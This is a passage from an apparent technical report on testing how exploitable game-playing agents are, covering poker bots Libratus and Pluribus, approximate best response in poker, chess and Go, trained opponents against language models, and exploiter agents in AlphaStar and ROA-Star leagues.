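The result is much weaker as a measure of exploitability. The professionals lost, so their score gives no useful lower bound. It shows that four experts with good tools and a financial incentive did not find a way to win in 20 days. Human opponents sometimes need longer. Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II video game programs as they gained experience against them.

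The overnight repairs also meant that Libratus changed during the match, so a bet size that worked one day might not work the next. The professionals could have spread the match over a longer period, but they chose to play on 20 consecutive days to give the program the least time for repairs. They played an average of 6,000 hands a day. If the standard error for the whole match was about 40 mbb/h, it was about 180 mbb/h for a single day. The daily results therefore can't show how exploitable any one version was, or how much the repairs helped.

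Brown and Sandholm argue that the repairs work against every opponent, because the self-improver computes an equilibrium response to a new bet size instead of exploiting the habits of the player who used it. That is mostly right, but two features made Libratus's policy depend on earlier play. Some of the added responses assumed that the opponent would always use the new size, and Libratus played these only against opponents who used it most of the time. It also switched between several blueprints, partly according to how the professionals opened their hands.

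Libratus also changed all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% when it first solved a subgame in each hand. This made its strategy harder for the professionals to learn, but it did not cause the same problem, because a fixed rule for choosing at random is part of a fixed policy, and a best response could take it into account.

### Equilibrium play with three players

With more than two players, as Facebook AI noted when it announced Pluribus, a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

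The Lemonade Stand Game showed how this can happen. A simpler game, invented for this report, gives a numerical example of the loss. Three players secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two.

One equilibrium is for everyone to toss a coin. Each player is then the odd one out a quarter of the time, which costs her 2, and in the majority half the time, which earns her 1:

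−2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 = 0

A player who always chooses heads or always chooses tails against two coin-tossers also earns zero, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. Everyone choosing heads is another equilibrium, since anyone who switched to tails would lose 2.

Suppose you toss a coin to choose heads or tails, while the other two players always choose heads. Each of you is playing a strategy from some equilibrium, and nobody is cheating. But you choose tails half the time and pay 2 whenever you do, so you lose 1 per game on average.

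With a copy of the agent in every seat, NashConv is still the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Three coin-tossers therefore have a NashConv of zero, although a coin-tosser can lose 1 a game. With two players, the one who deviates is the agent's only opponent, so NashConv covers everything that can happen to the agent. With three or more, it measures whether a group of copies is stable when one player deviates, but it doesn't limit how much a single copy can lose when the other players aren't copies.

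The training method, CFR, is also not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to make Pluribus consistently beat human experts rather than play an equilibrium.

### Pluribus against professionals

Pluribus computed its blueprint by self-play in eight days on a single server with 64 processor cores, for about $144 at cloud prices. During play it follows the blueprint in the first round and searches for a better strategy in later rounds. It doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it satisfies the frozen-agent condition better than Libratus did.

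Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, each with 10,000 hands. In the first, Pluribus played against five professionals from a pool of 13. In the second, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands this way.

| Format | Pluribus won (mbb/h) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
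| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| – against Elias | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| – against Ferguson | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

These results depend on AIVAT, a technique that corrects the score for luck. It uses the cards, the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions, and estimates of what other actions would have earned. Errors in these estimates don't bias the result. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard error in the first format would have been about 75 mbb/h, so a win of 48 mbb/h would have been weak evidence of skill. Even with it, a two-sided 95% interval for that format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h. The evidence that Pluribus beat the professionals is reasonable but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

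The first format was also a less demanding search for weaknesses than the 2017 match. The professionals could tell which player was Pluribus, but they were not supposed to use software for help with strategy while playing, or to discuss the experiment with anyone while it was running. Their pay rose with their winnings from anyone at the table, so a player who spotted a weak human had no reason to study the program instead.

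Brown and Sandholm suggest that because Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, the professionals had not found a weakness they could exploit. The data can't support much of a conclusion, because with 5,000 hands in each half of the experiment, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 50 mbb/h. Pluribus could have done nearly 100 mbb/h worse in the second half without the change being statistically significant.

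The second format is closer to a best-response test. All the human's opponents were copies of Pluribus, so he could win only by exploiting it. NashConv assumes the same arrangement, which was also used to test Solly in Liar's Poker. A copy of Pluribus in the human's place would average zero over the six seats, so any average winnings above zero for the human would be a lower bound on what a newcomer could gain. Elias and Ferguson both lost, which leaves the bound at zero. They played 5,000 hands each, while each of the four professionals who faced Libratus played about 30,000.

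### What collusion would add

Neither format tested Pluribus against opponents working together. The professionals were asked not to collude, which the rules of poker also forbid, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't collude deliberately because they had no information about who their opponents were.

To find the true worst case for one copy, a tester would have to control all five other seats and choose their strategies jointly. The game is then two-sided again, because the five opponents together win whatever the copy loses. In the coin game, two opponents can take 1 a game from a player who tosses a coin by agreeing always to choose heads. If she notices and starts choosing heads too, they can toss a secret coin before each game and both follow it, so that she loses 1 a game on average whatever she does.

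Colluders in poker can also gain by telling each other their cards. If a tester allows this, the result includes gains that no group of honest players could make, but forbidding it makes the calculation harder. The recursive method from Kuhn poker finds the best action at each information set for a single player who remembers everything she has seen. When there are several colluders who can't see one another's cards, the best action for one depends on what the others would do with hands she doesn't know, so the program can't compute each player's best actions separately.

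## Training an opponent to find the best response

A tester can train an opponent against the agent and use the opponent's winnings as a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. This helps in games where local search is hard to use because there is no good rule for valuing the positions where it stops looking ahead. Poker has such rules, but many games don't. Training takes far more computation than a shallow search and can fail without obvious signs, but it works in almost any game that a program can play.

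### Why freezing the agent makes learning easier

In self-play, both players keep changing, so a move that works well early in training may lose later. Once the tester freezes the agent, the agent's behaviour becomes part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards. The opponent then faces a single-player problem with fixed probabilities, for which reinforcement learning has standard methods. The optimal policy for this problem is the best response to the agent.

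Paper earns 0.25 a game throughout training against the agent that plays rock half the time, so a learner that tries every move often enough will settle on paper. The learner has no reason to cycle between moves, because the agent never reacts. It also doesn't need to learn exact probabilities, since at least one best response is deterministic. *Beyond Reasoning* gives this simplification as the reason its trained opponents could use a compact network.

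### How approximate best response works

Timbers and colleagues' method, approximate best response (ABR), combines the Bayesian inference of LBR with the tree search and neural network of AlphaZero. At each of the opponent's turns, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the probability of every hidden state the agent could be in, given the agent's policy and its actions so far. It then draws one state at random from this distribution.
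2. From that state, it plays out a possible continuation. It picks the opponent's moves by weighing their average results so far against the network's suggestions, and it draws the agent's moves from the agent's own policy.
3. When the continuation reaches the end of the game, the program records the payoff. If it reaches a position that is new to the search, it records the network's estimate of the payoff instead. It adds the result to the running averages of the moves that led there.
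4. After many repetitions (800 in the games with hidden information), it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The program then trains the network on the games it has played. The network learns to predict the search's move frequencies and the result of the game, so later searches start with better suggestions and estimates. These estimates replace LBR's assumption that betting stops after the next action.

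In the Kuhn poker example, when the opponent held the queen and the agent bet, the agent was three times as likely to hold the king as the jack. Out of 800 simulations, about 600 would give the agent the king and 200 the jack, and the search would average over them. The network's input includes only what the opponent can see, so its estimates are also averages over the hidden cards.

ABR has to list every possible hidden state with its probability. That is easy for two-card poker hands, but not for a game like Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. For such games, the tester has to use a method that learns only from the results of play.

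### How close it comes to the exact answer

Timbers and colleagues first tested ABR in two games small enough for an exact calculation. They ran it against an agent that played at random and one trained with A2C, the algorithm whose Leduc agent was slightly more exploitable than a random player. ABR stored its estimates either in a table with one entry per information set or in a neural network.

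| Game | Agent under test | ABR's estimates stored in | NashConv found by ABR | Exact NashConv | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | Table | 1.52 | 1.56 | 97% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | Network | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | Network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Table | 4.72 | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Network | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
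| Leduc poker | A2C | Network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |

The results with a table are close to exact, so most of the shortfall in Leduc comes from the network. These percentages may not carry over to strong agents, because both agents in the test had very large flaws. In absolute terms, the network version fell short by 0.67 against the random player and 0.32 against the A2C agent. If it fell short by as much against an agent with a true NashConv of 0.1, the trained opponent would lose and the tester would find no flaw.

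A second test used three simple Texas hold'em players whose exact NashConv values are known. The figures are in big blinds, with each method's share of the exact value in brackets.

| Agent under test | ABR | LBR | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99.1%) | 2.33 |
| Random | 8.71 (98.9%) | 5.69 (64.6%) | 8.80 |

*Approximate Exploitability* labels this table as limit hold'em in the caption but describes a no-limit game with four actions in the text. The result for the player who always calls suggests that the caption is right. The table gives 2.33 big blinds for this player. Half of that is 1,165 mbb/h, close to the 1,163 that Johanson and colleagues calculated for the same player in limit hold'em. In no-limit with stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response would win about 50 big blinds a hand against this player.

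LBR does well against this player because it correctly assumes that the agent will call. That doesn't explain why ABR missed almost a third of the available winnings against one of the simplest strategies in poker. ABR did much better than LBR against the random player, where an opponent has to plan several steps ahead. A tester who can run both methods should report the larger result.

In the same comparison, computing an exact best response to a stored Leduc strategy takes 30 microseconds, while training ABR takes 150 seconds, five million times as long. Timbers and colleagues see no strong case for ABR where an exact calculation is feasible. In large games, they ran ABR for one day, using 64 of Google's TPU processors to play games and another four to train the network.

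The share of the exact value also helps a tester compare results across agents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that adapts to its opponent by studying the opponent's earlier hands. They divided its winnings from each scripted opponent by the exact winnings of a best response, which they call the ceiling. In Leduc poker, the ceilings range from 0.52 a hand for a cautious player to 3.21 for one who bluffs heavily without a pair, so winning 0.5 a hand is almost perfect against the first and poor against the second.

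This changes the interpretation of one of the paper's main results. The agent won about 72% of the average ceiling from the eight opponents it had trained against, but only about 60% from twelve unfamiliar ones. Its winnings alone don't show this drop, because they rose from 1.10 to 1.16 a hand while the average ceiling rose from about 1.53 to 1.92.

The ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is close to zero. Murgoci and colleagues left out one Kuhn poker opponent with a ceiling of about 0.001, because the ratio would mostly have measured noise. Strong agents have low ceilings too, so a tester calibrating a method on them should also report the absolute shortfall.

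### Chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues also ran ABR against their own versions of AlphaZero in chess and Go. During its search, ABR predicted the agent's replies from the agent's network alone, but in the actual games the agent searched before each move.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's network without search | Cannot beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program | Beats the programs Pachi and GNU Go every time |
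| ABR against a random player | Draws about 10% of games | Wins almost every game |
| ABR against the AlphaZero agent | Exploits the version from 50,000 training steps, but none from 100,000 steps onwards | Exploits the agent at every search budget tested |

Timbers and colleagues think that ABR's network, which started from random weights, never won a game against the later versions of the chess agent and so had nothing to learn from. If every game ends in a loss, the results don't distinguish a good move from a bad one. They therefore don't take the chess result as evidence that the agent became sound somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 steps. Poker gives a losing learner more feedback, because it still wins some hands and loses fewer chips on others.

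A copy of the agent would have scored half the points against it, so an opponent that never wins is far from a best response. ABR's draws against a random player also show that it had trouble winning at chess at all. Three separate runs gave similar results, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. All three could still have shared a problem, and the team had not tuned the settings for the board games because of the cost.

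ABR may have failed partly because it predicted the agent's replies using the agent's network without search. With search, the chess agent could beat level 5 of Stockfish, but its network alone could not beat level 0, so ABR was planning against a much weaker player than the one it faced. In Go, the network was strong even without search, so the predictions were probably closer to the agent's real moves.

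### Is the scoring exploit a weakness in play?

ABR beat the Go agent because of how the game was scored. ABR kept placing stones until the board was almost full, and then both players passed, which ends the game. Some of ABR's stones were dead, meaning that the agent could have captured them. Human players would remove dead stones before counting, and the agent would win. Most computer Go programs count every stone left on the board, and under that rule ABR won.

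The agent predicted a win until the end. Its network gave passing a very low probability, so its search hardly explored a pass until late in the game. When it did, the network valued the resulting position at 1.0, a certain win. In one game, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the search had tried passing so often that the agent passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that the agent had seen such positions only at the start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that they were losing.

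This is a real weakness under the rules of the test, because exploitability depends on the payoffs, and the scoring rule determines the payoffs in Go. The opponent made only legal moves, and the agent could have captured the dead stones before passing. If the explanation about forgetting is right, the agent also trained under the same rule. It would probably lose games this way in a computer tournament with the same scoring.

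The exploit shows that the agent is not hard to beat under computer scoring, but it is little evidence of how well the agent plays under human rules. Two people at a board would agree that the stones were dead and give the agent the win. Timbers and colleagues compare the exploit to an image of random noise that a classifier labels as a dog.

To check which claim is affected, a tester can rescore the finished games with the dead stones removed. If the opponent no longer wins, the tester should train a new one under human scoring, because the first could already win without finding any other weakness. The later cyclic attack on KataGo captures large groups of living stones, so it does not depend on this difference in scoring.

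### Opponents trained from results alone

Several recent studies train their opponents with ordinary reinforcement learning, without ABR's search. This makes the test easy to run in a new game, but the opponent often gets little training.

In Liar's Poker, players bid on how many times a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands combined. *Beyond Reasoning* trained opponents for a million steps each against successive versions of Solly. In the three-player game, the opponents won about 1.0 unit a round from a version that had trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. The study calls these figures lower bounds.

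The trained opponent also exposed more weakness in Solly than human players did. Over 1,000 hands of the two-player game, it beat Solly by $12 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $3. Former Wall Street traders with decades of experience won $4 per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands and the standard error was $10. The trained opponent's result is four standard errors above zero, but the traders' result could be due to chance even if Solly had no weakness.

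*GARIP* compares self-play methods by training a new opponent against each finished agent. The method it proposes pulls the agent's policy towards the running average of its past policies. R-NaD pulls the policy towards an occasional snapshot of itself, and MMD pulls it towards a fixed reference. The table gives the trained opponent's average win rate over eight seeds.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | MMD | Plain self-play |
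|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

Some of these figures reflect a weak opponent rather than a robust agent. A copy of the GARIP agent would break even against the original, so the opponent's 43% in Connect Four gives no information about the agent's worst case. The opponents trained for only 400 updates, compared with 1,000 for the agents in the first three games.

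In Animal Shogi, a simplified form of Japanese chess, the plain self-play agent was hardest for the trained opponents to beat. It also won 59% of its games against the GARIP agent and 67% against the R-NaD agent. An opponent with little training may struggle against a strong player whether or not that player has a serious flaw, so the test partly measures playing strength.

The same problem affects the study's results in the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid. Trained opponents lost 11.3 on average to the GARIP agents and 1.7 to the plain self-play agents, but won 7.8 from the MMD agents. Only the MMD result shows a weakness. The other two may show which agent is harder to exploit with limited training, although *GARIP* acknowledges that the test can favour passive agents in games with infrequent rewards.

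*Reinforcement Learning*, Zihan Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, trained opponents against each of six Street Fighter II agents, using PPO with the same settings each time. The opponents' average win rates ranged from 88% to 100%.

| Training method of the agent | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating, left side | Opponent's win rate, left / right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | About 50 | 1082 | 96% / 91% |
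| Fictitious self-play | About 250 | 1079 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | About 250 | 1262 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | About 700 | 1682 | 94% / 94% |

The league-trained agent was rated 600 points higher than the independent PPO agent and trained for about 14 times as long, yet the opponents beat both almost every time. The thesis concludes that two-player training makes agents somewhat more robust than training against the game's built-in opponent. Agents trained the second way lost 99% of matches from both sides. The evidence for a difference is weak, because there were three seeds and most win rates were above 90%. The number of steps an opponent needed to win half its matches would probably distinguish the agents better.

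Human players could also exploit some of the weaknesses easily, and they beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

### Language models as the agent under test

A language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt can serve as the frozen agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. During training, the small model's reward rose and the large model's fell. Training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

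Trust-and-Split is not zero-sum, because both players can gain by cooperating. A rise in the opponent's reward therefore shows exploitation only if the agent also loses, as it did here. The study next tested an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, which produced a policy similar to tit-for-tat. The new opponent learned to cooperate with this agent instead of exploiting it. A single trained opponent can't establish the study's conclusion that the agent can't be exploited this way, though the earlier successes show that this kind of training can find exploits in some agents.

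*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains opponents against each side of a game in which crewmates try to identify a hidden imposter. At each stage of self-play, one test freezes the crewmates and trains an imposter against them, which gives a low estimate of the crewmates' win rate. Another freezes the imposter and trains new crewmates, which gives a high estimate. If both trained sides were exact best responses and the crewmates acted as one player, the gap between the estimates would equal NashConv. But weak training narrows the gap, so a small gap may mean that the policies are close to equilibrium or that neither test trained a strong opponent.

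Very small games allow a stronger check. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests language models on matching pennies with unequal prizes, where a player must choose unpredictably. For each prompt, the study uses half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's better action and the other half to measure the gain from it. It also estimates bounds on the gain for an opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities. The table shows the gains for three of the six models, as percentages of what the opponent would earn at equilibrium.

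| Model | Gain without a randomizer | Gain with a randomizer | Bounds for the ideal opponent, with a randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 0 to 14.3 |

All six models were much less exploitable when they had access to a randomizer. The opponent found no weakness in Claude Haiku 5.5 with a randomizer and lost slightly, but the data are also compatible with an ideal opponent gaining as much as 14.3%, more than the measured gain against Gemma. The author chose these analyses after reading the replies, so they are exploratory.

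### Running the test

Before testing agents in a large game, a tester should try her training method on a smaller one where she can compute the exact answer. Besides Leduc, she can use the five games for which Rudolph and colleagues released exact calculations. The mid-sized games that Fan and Farina used are more than 10,000 times as large as Leduc. She should include agents close to equilibrium in these trials, because a method that finds 95% of a random player's weakness may entirely miss the small weakness of a near-equilibrium agent.

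The chess failure suggests starting the opponent from a competent policy. Timbers and colleagues propose first training the opponent's network to predict the moves and results of games that the agent plays against itself. This requires records of those games but not the agent's weights. But an opponent trained to imitate the agent may also learn its mistakes. In Go, such an opponent might have shared the agent's false confidence about passing, whereas the one that found the exploit started from random weights. It is therefore worth training some opponents from imitation and others from random weights.

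A curriculum can also give the opponent some early wins. In chess, a tester could take the opponent that beat the agent's 50,000-step version and keep training it against slightly later versions, as the team that attacked KataGo did with its adversary. The tester could also increase the agent's search budget in stages.

Ding's thesis describes a schedule that would suit this training. The schedule is for training an agent against all of Street Fighter's characters, and it selects each character with a probability proportional to the agent's failure rate against that character. If the same rule were used to select versions of an agent, a learner that wins 90% of games against one version and 20% against another would face the second eight times as often. The reported result should still come only from games against the final version.

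Testers need to try several algorithms and settings as well as several seeds, because an unsuitable setup will fail however many times it is rerun. For ABR, the number of simulations per move had a very large effect in the games with hidden information, while the network's design made little difference. *Beyond Reasoning* had to use an unusually high learning rate to keep training from stalling. With a more ordinary rate, its opponents might have won less, which would have made Solly look more robust. The team also tried a network with layers four times as large, which won no more. Network size therefore probably wasn't the limit, but a better algorithm might still win more.

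The opponent should also train separately for each seat, because an agent's exploitability can differ between seats. Solly was about equally exploitable in all three seats, but in Street Fighter the PSRO agent lost 97% of matches on the left side and 88% on the right.

Finally, a report should include the opponent's learning curve as well as its final score. If the curve is still rising when training stops, a longer run would probably raise the lower bound. The curve can also show whether a change to the agent removed a weakness or only made it harder to find. When Timbers and colleagues gave their Go agent more search per move, the opponent took much longer to find the scoring exploit, but it still learned to win.

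## The exploiter agents in AlphaStar's league

Developers can also train exploiters while an agent is still learning, so that the agent can practise against the weaknesses the exploiters find. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near her own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

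Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so computing an exact best response is infeasible. The evidence about AlphaStar's worst-case performance comes from trained opponents and human players.

### How the league works

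AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained with reinforcement learning for 44 days. From time to time, the training program stored a frozen copy of each agent, called a player, in a collection called the league. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When the program stores a copy | When the agent restarts from human play |
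|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | One per race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and main players it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | One per race | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them if it rarely wins | When it wins over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
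| League exploiter | Two per race | All past players | When it wins over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

The step counts for AlphaStar come from *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). Each agent trained at about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had at most 22 hours for each attempt.

The main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while the league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Neither kind has to play well against anyone else. When an exploiter succeeds, a frozen copy of it joins the main agents' opponents. In Rock Paper Shotgun's interview *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals gave an example of what the main agents learned this way. Players often protect their base with a wall of buildings that has a gap in it, and AlphaStar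 learned to plug the gap with a single unit. Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning in general, but especially to the exploiters.

Most exploiters probably ran out of time before reaching the 70% target. At 50,000 steps a second, the time limits alone would have produced about 1,000 players in 44 days, and exploiters that reached the target early would have raised that number. The actual total was slightly below 900. The training speed is a rounded figure, so this is only a rough inference.

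### Choosing the hardest opponents

Fictitious self-play draws its opponents evenly from all past versions. In a large league, this wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play. If x(B) is the probability that the learning agent beats player B, the program selects B with probability

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

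where the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, and a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

Suppose the league has three players, which the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and p is 2.

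| Agent's win rate | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 27.8% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71.1% | 0.16 | 32% |

The squared weighting differs more from an even draw as the league grows. Suppose the agent wins 95% of games against each of 899 players but only 5% against a single exploiter. An even draw would select the exploiter in one of every 900 games, while the squared weighting would select it in 29% of games until the agent learned to beat it.

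Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average. That is close to minimising exploitability, but the worst result is measured only against players already in the league, so a strategy that no exploiter has found has no effect on training.

### What the exploiters added

To measure the exploiters' contribution, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues for 10 billion steps on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale and compared whole leagues by relative population performance.

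| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

On the paper's Elo scale, the 284-point gap between the first and last rows means the stronger agent should win about 76% of its games against the weaker one. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the opponents used for the ratings, which included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league. Only the main agent in the last row had trained against agents of that kind.

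In a related experiment, agents with similar ratings differed in their worst results against their own earlier versions. A main agent trained only by plain self-play was rated 1519, and one that split its games evenly between self-play and the prioritised method was rated 1540. Vinyals and colleagues also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its earlier versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the methods that included past opponents.

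### What relative population performance compares

Imagine two coaches who each pick a player from their own league without knowing the other's choice. They may choose at random, with whatever probabilities they like. If M contains the win rates of league A's players against league B's players, and p and q are the two coaches' equilibrium probabilities, the relative population performance of A is

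pᵀMq

This is the share of games that A's coach expects to win when both coaches choose optimally. Evenly matched leagues score 50% each, and the scores of any two leagues add up to 100%.

Vinyals and colleagues call this a measure of exploitability, but it covers only opponents in the other league. This rock-paper-scissors table shows the difference, with a tie counted as half a win.

| League A | League B | Optimal choice for A | A's relative population performance |
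|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Rock | 50% |
| Rock, paper | Rock | Paper | 100% |
| Rock, paper | Rock, paper, scissors | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 33% |

In the first row, the leagues tie although both are as exploitable as possible. In the second, A gets a perfect score by always playing paper, which would lose every game to scissors. The score measures A's distance from equilibrium only in the third row. B contains every pure strategy there, so the 17 points by which A falls short of 50% are what a best response would gain against A's best mixture. No StarCraft II league comes close to containing every strategy.

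The measure also assumes that a coach can choose from the whole league. People who played AlphaStar online faced one main agent for each race, and a single agent may be much easier to exploit than the best mixture of 900 players.

The rise from 6% to 62% is therefore good evidence that exploiters produce a better collection of strategies than main agents alone, but it doesn't show how much a new opponent could win against any of those strategies.

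### Did the main agents become harder to exploit?

Vinyals and colleagues give two main pieces of evidence that they did. First, the main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Second, the main agents improved against a set of validation agents that were never part of the league. Each of the validation agents followed one of 17 strategies that the team had chosen by hand, such as an early attack with flying units. (According to the caption of the relevant graph, the share of validation agents that beat the main agents rose over time. This is probably a slip, because the same caption presents the trend as evidence of robustness.)

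The main agents also formed few cycles as they improved. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games, and found about 3 million that involved an exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of exploiters explains only part of this gap. Han and colleagues calculate that each main agent contributed 86 players, which means that about one in 14,000 trios of main agents formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the other trios.

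The exploiters' success may have declined because the main agents had fewer weaknesses or because the exploiters were too weak to find them. Main agents never restarted, but main exploiters went back to imitating human play after every attempt. An exploiter's limit of 4 billion steps was about 19% of the steps its target had completed by day 5, but about 2% by day 44. The exploiters would therefore probably have become less successful even if the main agents' weaknesses had stayed the same. For comparison, the first adversary that reliably beat KataGo took an estimated 10% to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

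Han and colleagues point out, however, that the league exploiters' ratings kept rising even though these agents restarted every two days on average. An exploiter could therefore get from imitating humans to roughly the main agents' level within a few days. Main exploiters that won less than 20% of their games could also practise against older versions of their targets, which gave them some wins to learn from.

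Every agent in the league started from imitation of human games, and a penalty during training kept each one close to human play. This helped the exploiters find strategies that need thousands of correct steps, such as building flying units and using them well. An exploiter that began with random actions would be very unlikely to find such strategies. Starting from human play also made the exploiters more likely to find exploits that resembled human strategies than completely unfamiliar ones.

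The validation agents are more independent because the main agents never trained against them. But the validation agents learned to carry out particular strategies, not to beat the finished main agents. The results against them show whether the main agents could handle 17 plausible strategies, which is a much easier test than facing a best response.

### Games against people

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service for ranked games, where the final version played 30 games with each race. These games give a fair estimate of how well it plays against opponents who don't know what they are facing. But the team notes that the games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A human opponent had little chance to learn its habits, and the team stopped an earlier round of testing once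 players had begun to identify the accounts.

Even so, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues found published recordings of games in which strong players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player attacks early by building cannons close to the opponent's base. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to poor scouting, as AlphaStar seldom sent units to see what its opponent was doing. Han and colleagues describe another game, in which AlphaStar ignored a worker that had moved out of sight and then lost to an early attack with workers and defensive buildings.

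The cannon rush was also one of the strategies in the validation set. Main agents that did well against an agent trained to use a cannon rush could therefore still lose to a person who used it differently. A tester would have to repeat these attacks many times against the same version to establish how often they work, because a few recorded games aren't enough.

### More directed exploiters in ROA-Star

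Huang and colleagues at Tencent built a copy of AlphaStar's training system and ran it on a smaller scale for ten days. Its exploiters also gradually became unable to beat the main agent. The researchers suspected that an exploiter free to try anything has little chance of finding a strong opponent's weakness in the time it has. Their own system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue.

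The strategies come from human games. Each consists mainly of a build order, a list of the first 20 buildings and units to produce. ROA-Star records how often the main agent wins with each build order and how accurately the agent follows it. When an exploiter restarts, the program assigns it one of three roles.

- In 30% of cases, the exploiter starts as a copy of the latest main agent and receives a strategy with which the main agent wins often. It spends its whole attempt refining the details, so it tends to find weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
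- In 50% of cases, it starts from human play and receives a strategy that the main agent can't carry out well. It tends to find weaknesses in the main agent's overall plans.
- In the remaining 20%, it explores freely, like AlphaStar's exploiters.

Exploiters needed a new training signal to learn rare strategies. AlphaStar rewarded its main agents for how closely their overall build order matched the target, so an agent could earn most of the reward while leaving out key buildings. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only up to the first mistake, then trains the exploiter directly on the item it got wrong. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six unusual build orders. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to produce the last item, while those trained with ROA-Star's method produced it in 50% to 80% of the games in which they got every earlier item right.

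ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building and receive a reward for scouting that improves the prediction. To separate the effects, Huang and colleagues trained several leagues for five days each and recorded each main agent's win rate against whichever of the other main agents did best against it.

| League | Worst win rate of the main agent |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
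| With exploiters that follow random human strategies | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With ROA-Star's exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both | 50% |

Better exploiters and better scouting each helped, and combining them helped much more than either alone. The comparison lacks a league with twice the exploiter training and no other changes, so it can't show whether directing the exploiters works better than training them longer.

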